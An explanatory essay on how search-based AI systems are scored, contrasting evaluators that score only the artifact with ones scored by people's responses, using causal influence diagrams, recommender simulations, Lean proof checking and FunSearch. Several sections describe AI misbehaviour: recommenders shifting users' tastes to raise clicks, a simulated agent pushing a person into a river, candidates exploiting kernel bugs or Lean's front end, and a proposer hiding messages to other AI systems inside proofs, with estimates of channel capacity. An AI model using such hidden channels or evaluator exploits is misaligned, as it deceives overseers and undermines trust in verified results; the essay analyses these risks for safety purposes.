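# Artifact-scoped and world-scoped evaluators in search-based AI

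## What an evaluator scores: the object itself or the response to it

Many AI systems work by search. One program proposes candidate answers, another scores them, and the system keeps the best and starts again from those. Mathematicians have used such searches to find new constructions, and engineers to speed up software. Companies use them to choose headlines, advertisements and the code that ranks posts in a feed.

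A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof based on the proof alone, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether anyone ever looks at the proof again. A website that compares two headlines shows each to some of its visitors and counts the clicks. A proof can score better only because it is a better proof or because the checker has a fault, whereas a headline can also score better by changing the visitors.

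The claim at issue is that whether a search-based system stays tool-like depends more on what the scoring program scores than on whether a human can understand that program. "Tool-like" here means only that the search is under no pressure to influence people or its surroundings in order to score well. The term comes from a 2012 dispute over "tool AI".

### The search loop

A search loop proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. The proposer, today often a large language model, produces the candidates, and the evaluator scores each one. The artifact is the finished object that the search returns, such as a proof, program, design or text.

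*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the loop with the problem of finding a graph on 50 vertices that has as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. A traditional local search starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score improves. The score is the number of edges minus a penalty for any triangles or four-cycles.

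AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues tried on 67 mathematical problems, searches among programs that generate graphs instead of among the graphs themselves. A language model writes variations on some of the higher-scoring programs found so far. The evaluator, which is deterministic code usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores its output. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is itself a search method with a fixed time limit, for example 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best graph it finds in that time. They concede that these evolved methods are hard to interpret, but the score still depends only on the graph's edges, triangles and four-cycles.

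*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) puts such a search into one line. If $V$ is a function that assigns a number to every program $p$, the search looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_p V(p).$$

The evaluator $V$ takes only the program as input, with nothing from readers, customers or markets. According to the same work, this limits the method to domains that have evaluators. Nobody can write a $V$ that takes a headline and returns its appeal, so people who want to search over headlines use the public's response.

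Control of the search loop has recently begun to shift from humans to agents. In systems like AlphaEvolve, the language model only proposes candidates within a fixed loop that humans designed. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes an agent that runs the search itself, though a verifier still scores the results. Both designs raise the same question of what the score depends on.

### Scope and legibility

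An artifact-scoped evaluator's score depends only on the artifact and fixed data, not on how anyone or anything responds to the artifact. The proof checker and the edge-counting code are both artifact-scoped. So is an evaluator that scores candidates on a frozen log, a record of past behaviour completed before the search started. Last year's click log, for example, records what people did, but no candidate can change it.

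A world-scoped evaluator's score depends on how people or surroundings respond to the artifact. Neither "artifact-scoped" nor "world-scoped" is an established term. The closest published distinction is between two diagrams of a content recommender, discussed below, which differ in whether the system's reward depends on the clicks users make or on clicks a model predicts.

A world-scoped evaluator scores either a measured response or a predicted one. A measured response is one that happened and was recorded, as in a live test (or A/B test), which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of real users and compares the results. Firms routinely run such tests on their recommender systems. A predicted response is an estimate from a model or simulation of people or surroundings.

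An evaluator that predicts people's responses with a simulator counts as world-scoped because it computes a response. In a narrow sense, its score depends only on the artifact and fixed data, as an artifact-scoped score does, because the simulator's code is fixed and no real person reacts to the candidates during the search. But the search will favour candidates that influence the simulated people, and if the simulator is accurate, the winning candidate will influence real people once deployed.

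Legibility is a separate property. An evaluator is legible if a competent person can read and understand its scoring rule, unlike a large neural network. Legibility describes only the rule, not the proposer, the artifact or the process that the rule measures. For example, "count the clicks" is about as legible as a rule can be, even though what happens in a visitor between seeing a headline and clicking on it is not legible at all.

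Evaluators of either scope can have faults. An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores high because of such a fault, without doing the task. If the graph evaluator's author forgot to check for four-cycles, the search would soon return a graph full of them. Such a failure is sometimes serious, but the search produces it without influencing anyone.

### Paths from the candidate to the score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a formal test for this pressure. It uses causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, with no cycles. A square node stands for the decision, a diamond for the quantity that the decision-maker maximises, and round nodes for everything else. An arrow into the decision shows what information is available when the decision is made. Any other arrow means that the first node can directly affect the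 second. In a search loop, the decision is the choice of candidate, the diamond is the score, and the round nodes are whatever lies between or around them.

A variable carries a control incentive if influencing it is a way to raise the score. The term does not imply that the software has wishes or motives. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) ask whether control over the variable would be useful and whether the decision can affect it. Their example is a lecturer who cares about test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. Attendance carries a control incentive because the decision affects attendance, which in turn affects test results. Student illness also affects the results, but it carries no control incentive because the decision cannot affect it. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* summarises control incentives as what the agent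 is "both interested and able to control".

The formal definition compares two expected scores. Let $S$ be the score under a best possible policy, and $I$ the information available at the decision. Let $X_d$ be the value that the variable $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, and $S(X_d)$ the score that would follow if $X$ took that value and the best decision otherwise stood. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every best policy, some decision $d$ gives

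$$E\big(S(X_d)\,|\,I\big) - E\big(S\,|\,I\big) \neq 0.$$

The decision affects the score partly through $X$ if the expected score changes when the best decision stays in place but $X$ alone takes the value that some other decision would have given it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, a control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the score. One can therefore often check for such an incentive from the diagram alone. In their example, a recommender selects posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. Opinion therefore lies on a path from posts to score, and the recommender may gain by shifting it, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions and make the user easier to predict.

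Carey and colleagues also propose a fix that changes only the score. The system earns its reward for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. It can then no longer raise its reward by changing the user's opinions, but it still has reason to pick posts the user would like, because those raise the predicted clicks. The fix works only if the model's predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, so they suggest training the model on data in which each user saw a single post.

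The test is limited because a diagram can show that an incentive to influence something is absent but not that one is present, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means only that $Y$ can depend on $X$, and in the actual relationship it may not. This is consistent with the theorem's "if and only if", because the theorem guarantees the incentive only for at least one set of relationships with those arrows. The proof constructs such a set by making each variable along the path copy the one before it.

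If the diagram is right, then, missing arrows come close to guaranteeing that there is no incentive, and a path is a reason to check for one. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues list this as a weakness of the method, along with its need for causal knowledge that people may not have. They add that the need for causal knowledge is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the system and its objective.

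### Two ranking rules and four evaluators

An invented example shows how scope differs from legibility. A feed can rank its posts by rule A or rule B. Under rule A, users click on 10% of the posts they see in week one and again in week two. Under rule B, they click on 8% in week one and 14% in week two. Assume that the whole rise occurs because a week of B's posts shifts users' tastes towards what B shows them, and that the shift takes effect at the start of week two.

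| Evaluator | Scope | Rule A | Rule B | Selected | Can changed tastes reach the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen log from before the test | Artifact | 10 | 8 | A | No |
| One-week live test | World, measured | 10 | 8 | A | No |
| Two-week live test | World, measured | 10 | 11 | B | Yes |
| Simulator with changing tastes | World, predicted | 10 | 11 | B | Yes, as simulated tastes |

All four evaluators add up clicks. If the simulator, too, is a page of readable code, a competent person could check any of the four in an afternoon. The evaluators in the table are then equally legible and differ only in scope, and the choice between the rules changes with scope.

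The formal definition leads to the same conclusions. In the two-week test, the best choice is B, with an average of 11%. If users saw B's posts but had the tastes they would have had under A, B's score would fall to 8% in both weeks, so tastes carry a control incentive. In the one-week test, the best choice is A, with 10%. Giving A's users the tastes that B would have produced would not change the score, because the new tastes arrive after scoring ends, so tastes carry no control incentive.

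The one-week test is world-scoped by any reasonable reading, since real people respond and the score counts their responses, yet it selects the same rule as the frozen log. World scope therefore does not create a control incentive for every feature of the surroundings. In this test, there is a control incentive for the clicks in week one but not for people's tastes in week two. Which features a world-scoped search has an incentive to control depends on which responses the score counts and for how long.

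A short window is not a dependable protection either. A team that runs one-week tests back to back on the same two groups of users will see A win the first, 10 to 8, and B win the second, 14 to 10. Neither test measures changes that happen after it ends, but the second begins with users whose tastes B has already changed. The recommender repair of Everitt and colleagues is more dependable here, because a simulator that holds tastes at their original values would score B at 8 every week and select A however long it ran.

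### Selection without a planner

The two-week test selects rule B even if the rule doesn't refer to users' tastes and was written without regard to week two. The rule may be a few lines, written by a person or a language model, that give extra weight to a certain kind of post.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this kind of selection in simulations. They trained many learners side by side, each maximizing only its reward at the current step, and added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. In one test, each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned a learner half a point more at the current step but lowered its reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that maximizes only current reward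 should defect, and without the outer loop almost all of them did. With the outer loop and a large population, the learners often came to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later, although each was still trained to maximize only current reward.

The effect persisted even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and previous moves. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better state that its earlier move created. Consecutive weekly tests on the same users favour rule B for much the same reason.

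They then simulated a news recommender whose users, by design, grow more interested in whatever topic they see at the top of the page and return more often if they liked it. Twenty recommenders tried to predict clicks, with a round of selection every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster than it did without selection, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. This is weak evidence about real feeds, because the simulation has the drift built in. It does show that selection on results can amplify such a drift when the learner itself cannot plan for it.

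Krueger and colleagues also call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour, and pursued if the learner actually does it. A path in a diagram bears only on whether an incentive can be present. A recommender may therefore have an open path through its users' tastes but leave those tastes alone for years, until someone adds a layer of selection on top.

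The same principle appears in work on the motives that training might produce in AI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states the general principle that training selects a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes it to be selected. On this account, a "motivation" describes what the model does and need not correspond to any goal-like mechanism inside it.

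### The two-by-two

Since scope and legibility are separate properties, an evaluator can combine them in four ways.

| | Artifact-scoped | World-scoped |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Proof checker; code that counts edges | Click count in a live test |
| Not legible | Neural network that scores positions in Go | Neural network that predicts readers' reactions to a text |

A proof checker is both legible and artifact-scoped, so its good behaviour could be due to either property. A neural network that predicts reactions has neither property, so it is suspect under either explanation. Only the Go network and the click count, which each have one of the two properties, can show whether scope or legibility matters more. If scope matters more, a search guided by the unreadable Go network should be tool-like and a search guided by the readable click count should not. If legibility matters more, the reverse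 should be true.

Legibility is still useful in other ways. A person who can read the evaluator can find the missing four-cycle check before the search does, and can see that the live test runs for two weeks rather than one. Reading the code helps a person draw the diagram but does not remove any of its arrows, and reading the line that counts clicks will not reveal that rule B changes tastes.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

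One serious objection is that the claim can hardly be false. An artifact-scoped evaluator, by definition, ignores how people respond to the candidate, so no path runs from the candidate through people to the score. By the theorem, there is then no control incentive on people's opinions and habits. Tool-like safety, as defined above, is the absence of pressure to influence them, so the claim follows from the definitions without any reference to legibility.

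The objection is mostly right, so the easy half of the claim deserves little credit. But designers can be wrong about what they have built. An evaluator that looks artifact-scoped on paper still runs on a physical machine, and if a candidate can alter that machine, its effects on the world can change its score. For world-scoped evaluators, the theorem shows only that rewarding influence is possible, so whether a given live test does so is an empirical question.

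The claim becomes empirical if "tool-like" means that the system does less harm. Removing a control incentive does not guarantee this, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, using another version of the simulated news recommender. They scored the recommenders as though users' preferences had developed independently of what the recommenders showed them, so the recommenders gained nothing by shifting those preferences. Preferences then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. Such a design is therefore safe only if the thing at risk can withstand influence that nobody is aiming at it, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They regard stability as easy to disprove by example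 but hard to prove.

Another of their simulations shows that removing an agent's incentive to use a person as a means does not make it look after that person. The agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, and a person stands on the short path beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person into the water and collects 10 points. An agent trained with the incentive removed takes the long way round for 1 point, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

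In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) had made the related criticism that a system can systematically influence a variable without having a control incentive on it, if the variable is statistically related to the score. In replies to their post, developers of the concept agreed that a variable isn't safe just because it has no control incentive, since the system may change it as a side effect of pursuing its real objective. Farquhar and colleagues give a worrying example in which the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

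The same can happen in the ranking example. Suppose that rule A, chosen using the frozen log, shows people more and more of what they already like and slowly narrows their interests. A would still score best on the log, and although nothing in that selection rewards changing users, they would change anyway. A world-scoped search might run for years on people whose tastes hardly change. Both outcomes would count against the claim if the measure is harm, but not if it is the control incentive.

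## Proof search with a machine checker

A proof checker is both legible and artifact-scoped, so it can't show which property matters more, but it illustrates what a closed evaluator leaves uncontrolled. This now matters in practice because mathematicians are receiving proofs from AI that none of them can read.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

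```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that, for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds then so does "q and p". The second line is the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement. Here `h` is the assumption that "p and q" holds, so `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. `And.intro` joins two proofs in the order given, so the second line proves "q and p". This matches the statement, and Lean accepts the proof. If `h.left` came first, the line would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

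A part of Lean called the kernel makes this comparison. Freer and Subramanian, in *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The rest of Lean expands shorthand and fills in routine steps. Mistakes there do no harm as long as the kernel rejects any bad proofs they produce.

A search loop can use the kernel's result as its score. For a fixed statement $T$, let $V(p) = 1$ if the kernel accepts $p$ as a proof of $T$, and $V(p) = 0$ otherwise. A score of 0 doesn't show how close the candidate came, so many provers build a proof step by step. After each step, Lean reports what remains to be proved.

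### From Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Early provers of this kind were weak. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that the language-model prover GPT-f solved about 29% of the competition problems in a benchmark, with eight attempts at each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did much better. A neural network proposed the next steps of a Lean proof and a tree search explored them. In training, each proof that Lean accepted made the network more likely to propose similar steps. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand.

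General-purpose models have since been used on open research problems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reports ten results on long-standing problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed each result cost under $2,000 but did not say how many attempts failed.

On 6 October, OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to an unreleased model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

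OpenAI therefore can't have used Lean's output to decide which of these results to publish. Human readers have to check the results without certificates. A search that scored proofs by whether readers found them convincing would be world-scoped, and a convincing but incorrect proof would score as well as a correct one.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places certain zeros of a function on a single line and so constrains how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the maintainers and users of Lean and of Mathlib, its mathematics library, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check, which he describes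 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and two separately written kernels found no errors.

Alpöge himself had not digested the argument when he presented it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Mathematicians can understand the evaluator in this case, but not the artifact it checks. They had accepted this combination before for a less prominent problem. Yu and Jia mention a 2016 result in combinatorics whose certificate takes up about 200 terabytes.

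The Clay Mathematics Institute uses a different test to award its million-dollar prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. This rule is sensible for a prize, but a search that used it as a score would be rewarded for persuading mathematicians.

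### Yudkowsky's one-bit oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* uses the Riemann hypothesis as its example of a safe question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote it as a two-speaker dialogue years before any prover could attempt the hypothesis. The dialogue's second half exists only as rough notes.

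Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding ways it could still affect the world. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link, and he replies that it can manipulate the people who receive its answers. She limits the answers to a few bits, and he points out that their timing also carries information. She fixes the timing and suggests asking which of two policies is better, and he objects that the answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

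In Alice's last design, the AI can only submit proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob grants that "this complete system might actually work".

The concession makes sense because, if the verifier is sound, a 1 can mean only that the chosen theorem has a proof, however cunning the AI is. Nobody reads the proof, but the AI can still withhold one it has found. A reader's reply beneath the dialogue warns that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble anyway, presumably because its silences could influence what people ask next.

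The safety of Alice's design thus depends on both the evaluator's scope and the thermite. The verifier makes the score depend only on the proof, and the thermite keeps the proof away from people. Today's provers use a verifier but don't keep their proofs away from people.

### How useless is it?

Bob grants that the box might be safe but calls it useless. He asks how knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would save the world. Alice answers that the box could take mathematics beyond what humans would achieve in two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI rarely knows exactly which theorem it wants, because most of its work is coming up with the theorems. He says that if the box had been available all along, MIRI's field would be perhaps a week or a month ahead of where it is now. By "useless" he means useless for preventing a catastrophe, a far more demanding standard than most mathematicians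 apply.

Even the verifier's single bit of output is quite useful by ordinary standards. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and if a sound verifier accepted a proof of the hypothesis, all of those theorems would hold unconditionally, even if no one had read the proof.

The checker's pass-or-fail result may be more useful in software, because once a program and a specification of its behaviour are fixed, an engineer mainly wants to know whether the program meets the specification. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists a Microsoft Research report from July 2026 on using Lean to verify production cryptographic code. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes start-ups that hope to do the same for software in general.

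Metz also explains why part of Bob's argument still holds. A prover doesn't help much until someone has written down how the program should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

Proof search with a machine checker is therefore useful in mathematics and probably in software. The charge that it is useless still holds for averting catastrophe, because nobody has named a theorem whose proof would protect people from a dangerous AI. Much of the value of the recent results also comes from publishing the arguments, which Alice's design forbids.

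### How much a proof can carry

The oracle returns a 0 or a 1 for each of $k$ preset theorems, so it has $2^k$ possible outputs and releases at most $\log_2 2^k = k$ bits. Publishing a one-megabyte file can release up to eight million bits.

| What leaves the system | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| One verdict, released at a fixed time | 1 bit |
| One verdict, with its second of arrival visible over a day | about 17 bits |
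| Verdicts on 4,000 preset theorems, released at a fixed time | 4,000 bits |
| A one-megabyte proof | 8 million bits |
| A proof of 17 million lines, at an assumed 40 bytes a line | about 5.4 billion bits |

Bob worried about timing because, as the row on timing shows, a verdict's arrival time can reveal more than the verdict itself. The 4,000 verdicts correspond to one preset theorem for each problem that OpenAI posed. The whole exercise would then have released at most 500 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

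These are upper limits, and the kernel lowers them by rejecting nearly every possible file. If $N$ files of a given size would pass as proofs of the theorem, the author can convey $\log_2 N$ bits by choosing among them. But $N$ is still enormous. A proof with 1,000 lemmas that don't depend on one another can list them in $1000!$ orders, enough to encode about 8,500 bits, or roughly a kilobyte, without changing any lemma. Names, comments and unnecessary steps can encode far more.

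The Riemann proof gives some idea of how much the length of an accepted proof can vary. Five days after its release, Rubinstein reports, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. The kernels accepted both proofs, though the new one is less than half a percent of the original's length.

The AI may choose fewer bits than it releases. The reply beneath Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests recovering a full solution through yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a solution that starts with 1, or one that starts with 0. If many solutions exist, the AI can influence which one emerges by declining to answer some questions. The questioner can prevent this by asking only about the first solution in dictionary order. Every bit is then determined in advance, and the AI can only answer or stay silent. This could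 work for small problems, but it is probably hopeless for a long proof, because someone would have to show that no earlier string of symbols is also a valid proof, which may be much harder than proving the theorem.

### A proposer with aims of its own

If the proposer tends, for whatever reason, to pursue something besides proofs, it could use the spare room in a published proof to leave messages for other AI systems, or to promote an idea that leads researchers in a direction it favours. Bob raises this danger when Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well as prove them. He fears that the AI would smuggle a trick into the design of future AI.

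An artifact-scoped evaluator does not prevent this. Every valid proof scores 1, with or without a hidden message, so selecting for high scores neither favors nor discourages hidden messages, and a tendency to add them can persist through any amount of selection.

How worrying this is depends on how the proposer was trained. AlphaProof learned which steps to prefer from whether Lean accepted its proofs. The general-purpose models that now write proofs have learned from many other sources, commonly including people's ratings of their answers. A loop with a closed evaluator may therefore contain a proposer trained partly with a world-scoped evaluator.

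The people who checked the Riemann proof guarded against one version of the danger, which is that Lean files are programs and compiling one can run code on the reader's machine. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their kernels on an inert export of the proof, where malicious code in the source could not reach them. This protects the verdict and the computer but not a reader. Rubinstein scanned the source for unproved assumptions, which is a different task from looking for messages. He also used Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped write the proof, but he published the scripts so that others could repeat the check.

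Two precautions would narrow the channel. A score that penalises length would reward removing padding, and having an unrelated system rewrite the proof would destroy most hidden encodings. The short Riemann proof is a poor example of such a rewrite because Claude worked on both versions. Neither precaution would remove an idea that is part of the argument itself, and people publish proofs largely so that others can learn such ideas. The objection is therefore a valid reason not to trust the whole system on the strength of its evaluator, but it does not show that the evaluator creates any pressure to influence people.

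### Where the failures stop

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, which may not mean what people think. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A careless version in Lean quantifies over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and setting all three numbers to 0 refutes it. This slip is harmless because a false statement has no proof, but a statement that is weaker than intended is more troublesome because it may well be provable.

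Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. He adds that OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit is harsher about a later OpenAI result on the equations behind particle physics. He argues that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes.

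In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. If so, the Lean code gives no assurance about the written proof. The formal theorem still holds if its statement is right and the kernel is sound, even if the written proof is wrong.

A wrong statement misleads people about what has been proved until someone reads it, and some statements are much harder to read than others. Leech and colleagues describe a nine-line statement about the zeta function that relies on Mathlib's own definition. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of those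 definitions. Because the statement is part of the scoring rule, an evaluator with a short, readable kernel can still be hard to read as a whole.

An unnoticed axiom is easier to catch. An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, and an author can add one in a line:

```
axiom shortcut : False
```

If a proof rests on a false assumption, the kernel could accept a proof of any theorem, because everything follows from a falsehood. The kernel is still working correctly, since the theorem does follow from the assumption. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The package index Reservoir describes Comparator, a tool that takes a trusted file with the intended statement, an untrusted file with the proof and a list of permitted axioms, and rejects proofs that use any other axiom. Another tool on Reservoir flags proofs that rely on the output of compiled code, and so depend on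 the compiler as well as the kernel. Any competent audit would catch this kind of failure. Rubinstein's audit of the Riemann proof found only Lean's three standard axioms.

A fault in the kernel is more serious because the audit may not detect it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel had accepted it. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check certain unused parameters in a data type, so a malformed term there could yield a proof of a falsehood. He says his team pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

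Cross-checking had also failed. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted the same proof because of an unrelated fault that its developers had just fixed. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of it. Lean's source code is public, so legibility had not been enough to prevent either fault.

The developers responded by shipping Lean with four additional checkers, or kernels, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude, under close human supervision, wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction. Some trust is still needed, because that proof assumes that set theory is consistent and was checked by the official kernel. The compiler must also be trusted, so the developers translated con-leche into another programming language. A false proof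 would now have to pass several programs that are unlikely to share a fault.

Even the Collatz exploit did not score by influencing people. It directly produced a false certificate, which could do harm if people relied on it, for instance to deploy faulty cryptographic code. But that harm would not have helped the candidate win.

Other faults lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a nonsensical short proof because of a bug in how it splits up text. De Moura warns that an attacker could bypass Lean's front end by writing its compiled files directly or by changing the computer's memory. If a candidate does this, the evaluator is no longer artifact-scoped in practice.

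## Program search on fixed inputs, from cap sets to a data-centre scheduler

A search loop can also return a program, which, unlike a proof, does something every time it runs. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for programs. Their evaluators are mostly short pieces of ordinary code that run each candidate on fixed inputs and, like Lean's kernel, are legible and artifact-scoped. One program AlphaEvolve found now helps place computing jobs across all of Google's data centres, so it is a good test of how well a closed, or artifact-scoped, score protects people.

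### Scoring a cap set by hand

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues tried FunSearch, which dates from 2023, on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The problem is to find the largest cap set in a given number of dimensions.

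In two dimensions there are nine points. Take (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Four triples need checking:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is zero modulo 3, so this is a cap set and its score is 4. Adding (2,2) breaks the rule, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is zero modulo 3. Adding any of the four remaining points also breaks it. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four points.

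An evaluator that does this in any number of dimensions takes a few lines of Python:

```
def score(points):
    for a, b, c in combinations(points, 3):
        if all((x + y + z) % 3 == 0 for x, y, z in zip(a, b, c)):
            return None
    return len(points)
```

The function takes a list of points and returns its length, or nothing if the list breaks the rule, so the result doesn't depend on a reader's opinion of the list.

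### What FunSearch edits, runs and stores

In FunSearch, people write a fixed program, called a skeleton, that goes through all the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities.

The search starts from a function that gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, it keeps exactly the points that contain no 2. Three different points made of 0s and 1s can't sum to zero modulo 3, because a coordinate's sum is a multiple of 3 only when all three entries agree. A point that contains a 2 always completes a forbidden triple with two earlier points, one with 0 in place of each 2 and the other with 1. The starting function therefore yields $2^n$ points in $n$ dimensions, or 4 in two dimensions and 256 in eight.

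In each round, FunSearch takes two stored functions, favouring short ones that score well, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. It adds the first line of a new function below them, and the language model completes it. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the resulting set. If the code takes too long, uses too much memory or returns an invalid set, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise, FunSearch stores the function and its score in a database for later prompts.

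FunSearch divides its database into separate populations, or islands, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other idea. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top function from a surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from the language model. They didn't train the model on the results, so selection acted only on the stored functions.

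The table compares the cap sets that the starting function produces, with ties broken in dictionary order, to the best ones known before FunSearch and to those that FunSearch found.

| Dimensions | Constant priority | Best known before | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 64 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 128 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 256 | 496 | 512 |

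Only the last row, for eight dimensions, was a new result. It is still impressive, because earlier record sets in eight dimensions relied on elaborate ways of combining smaller sets, and nobody had given FunSearch any such method.

The winning function is a page of `if` statements with odd-looking multipliers, but people could learn from it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that it repeatedly compares entries at matching distances from the two ends of a point, and they used this to describe the 512 points as four groups of 128.

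Reading the code paid off again on a related question, which is how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions, the growth rate is

$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on $C$. The four points in two dimensions give $4^{1/2} = 2$, and the 512 points in eight give $512^{1/8} \approx 2.18$. Mathematicians already had 2.2180 from a cleverer construction, and FunSearch first raised that to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed in the code that the function treated certain groups of coordinates alike, restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and reached 2.2202. The known upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

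### Whole files instead of one function

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from single functions to entire files. An engineer marks the parts of a program that may change. The prompt contains the current program along with earlier ones and their scores. The language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty and stores it with its scores.

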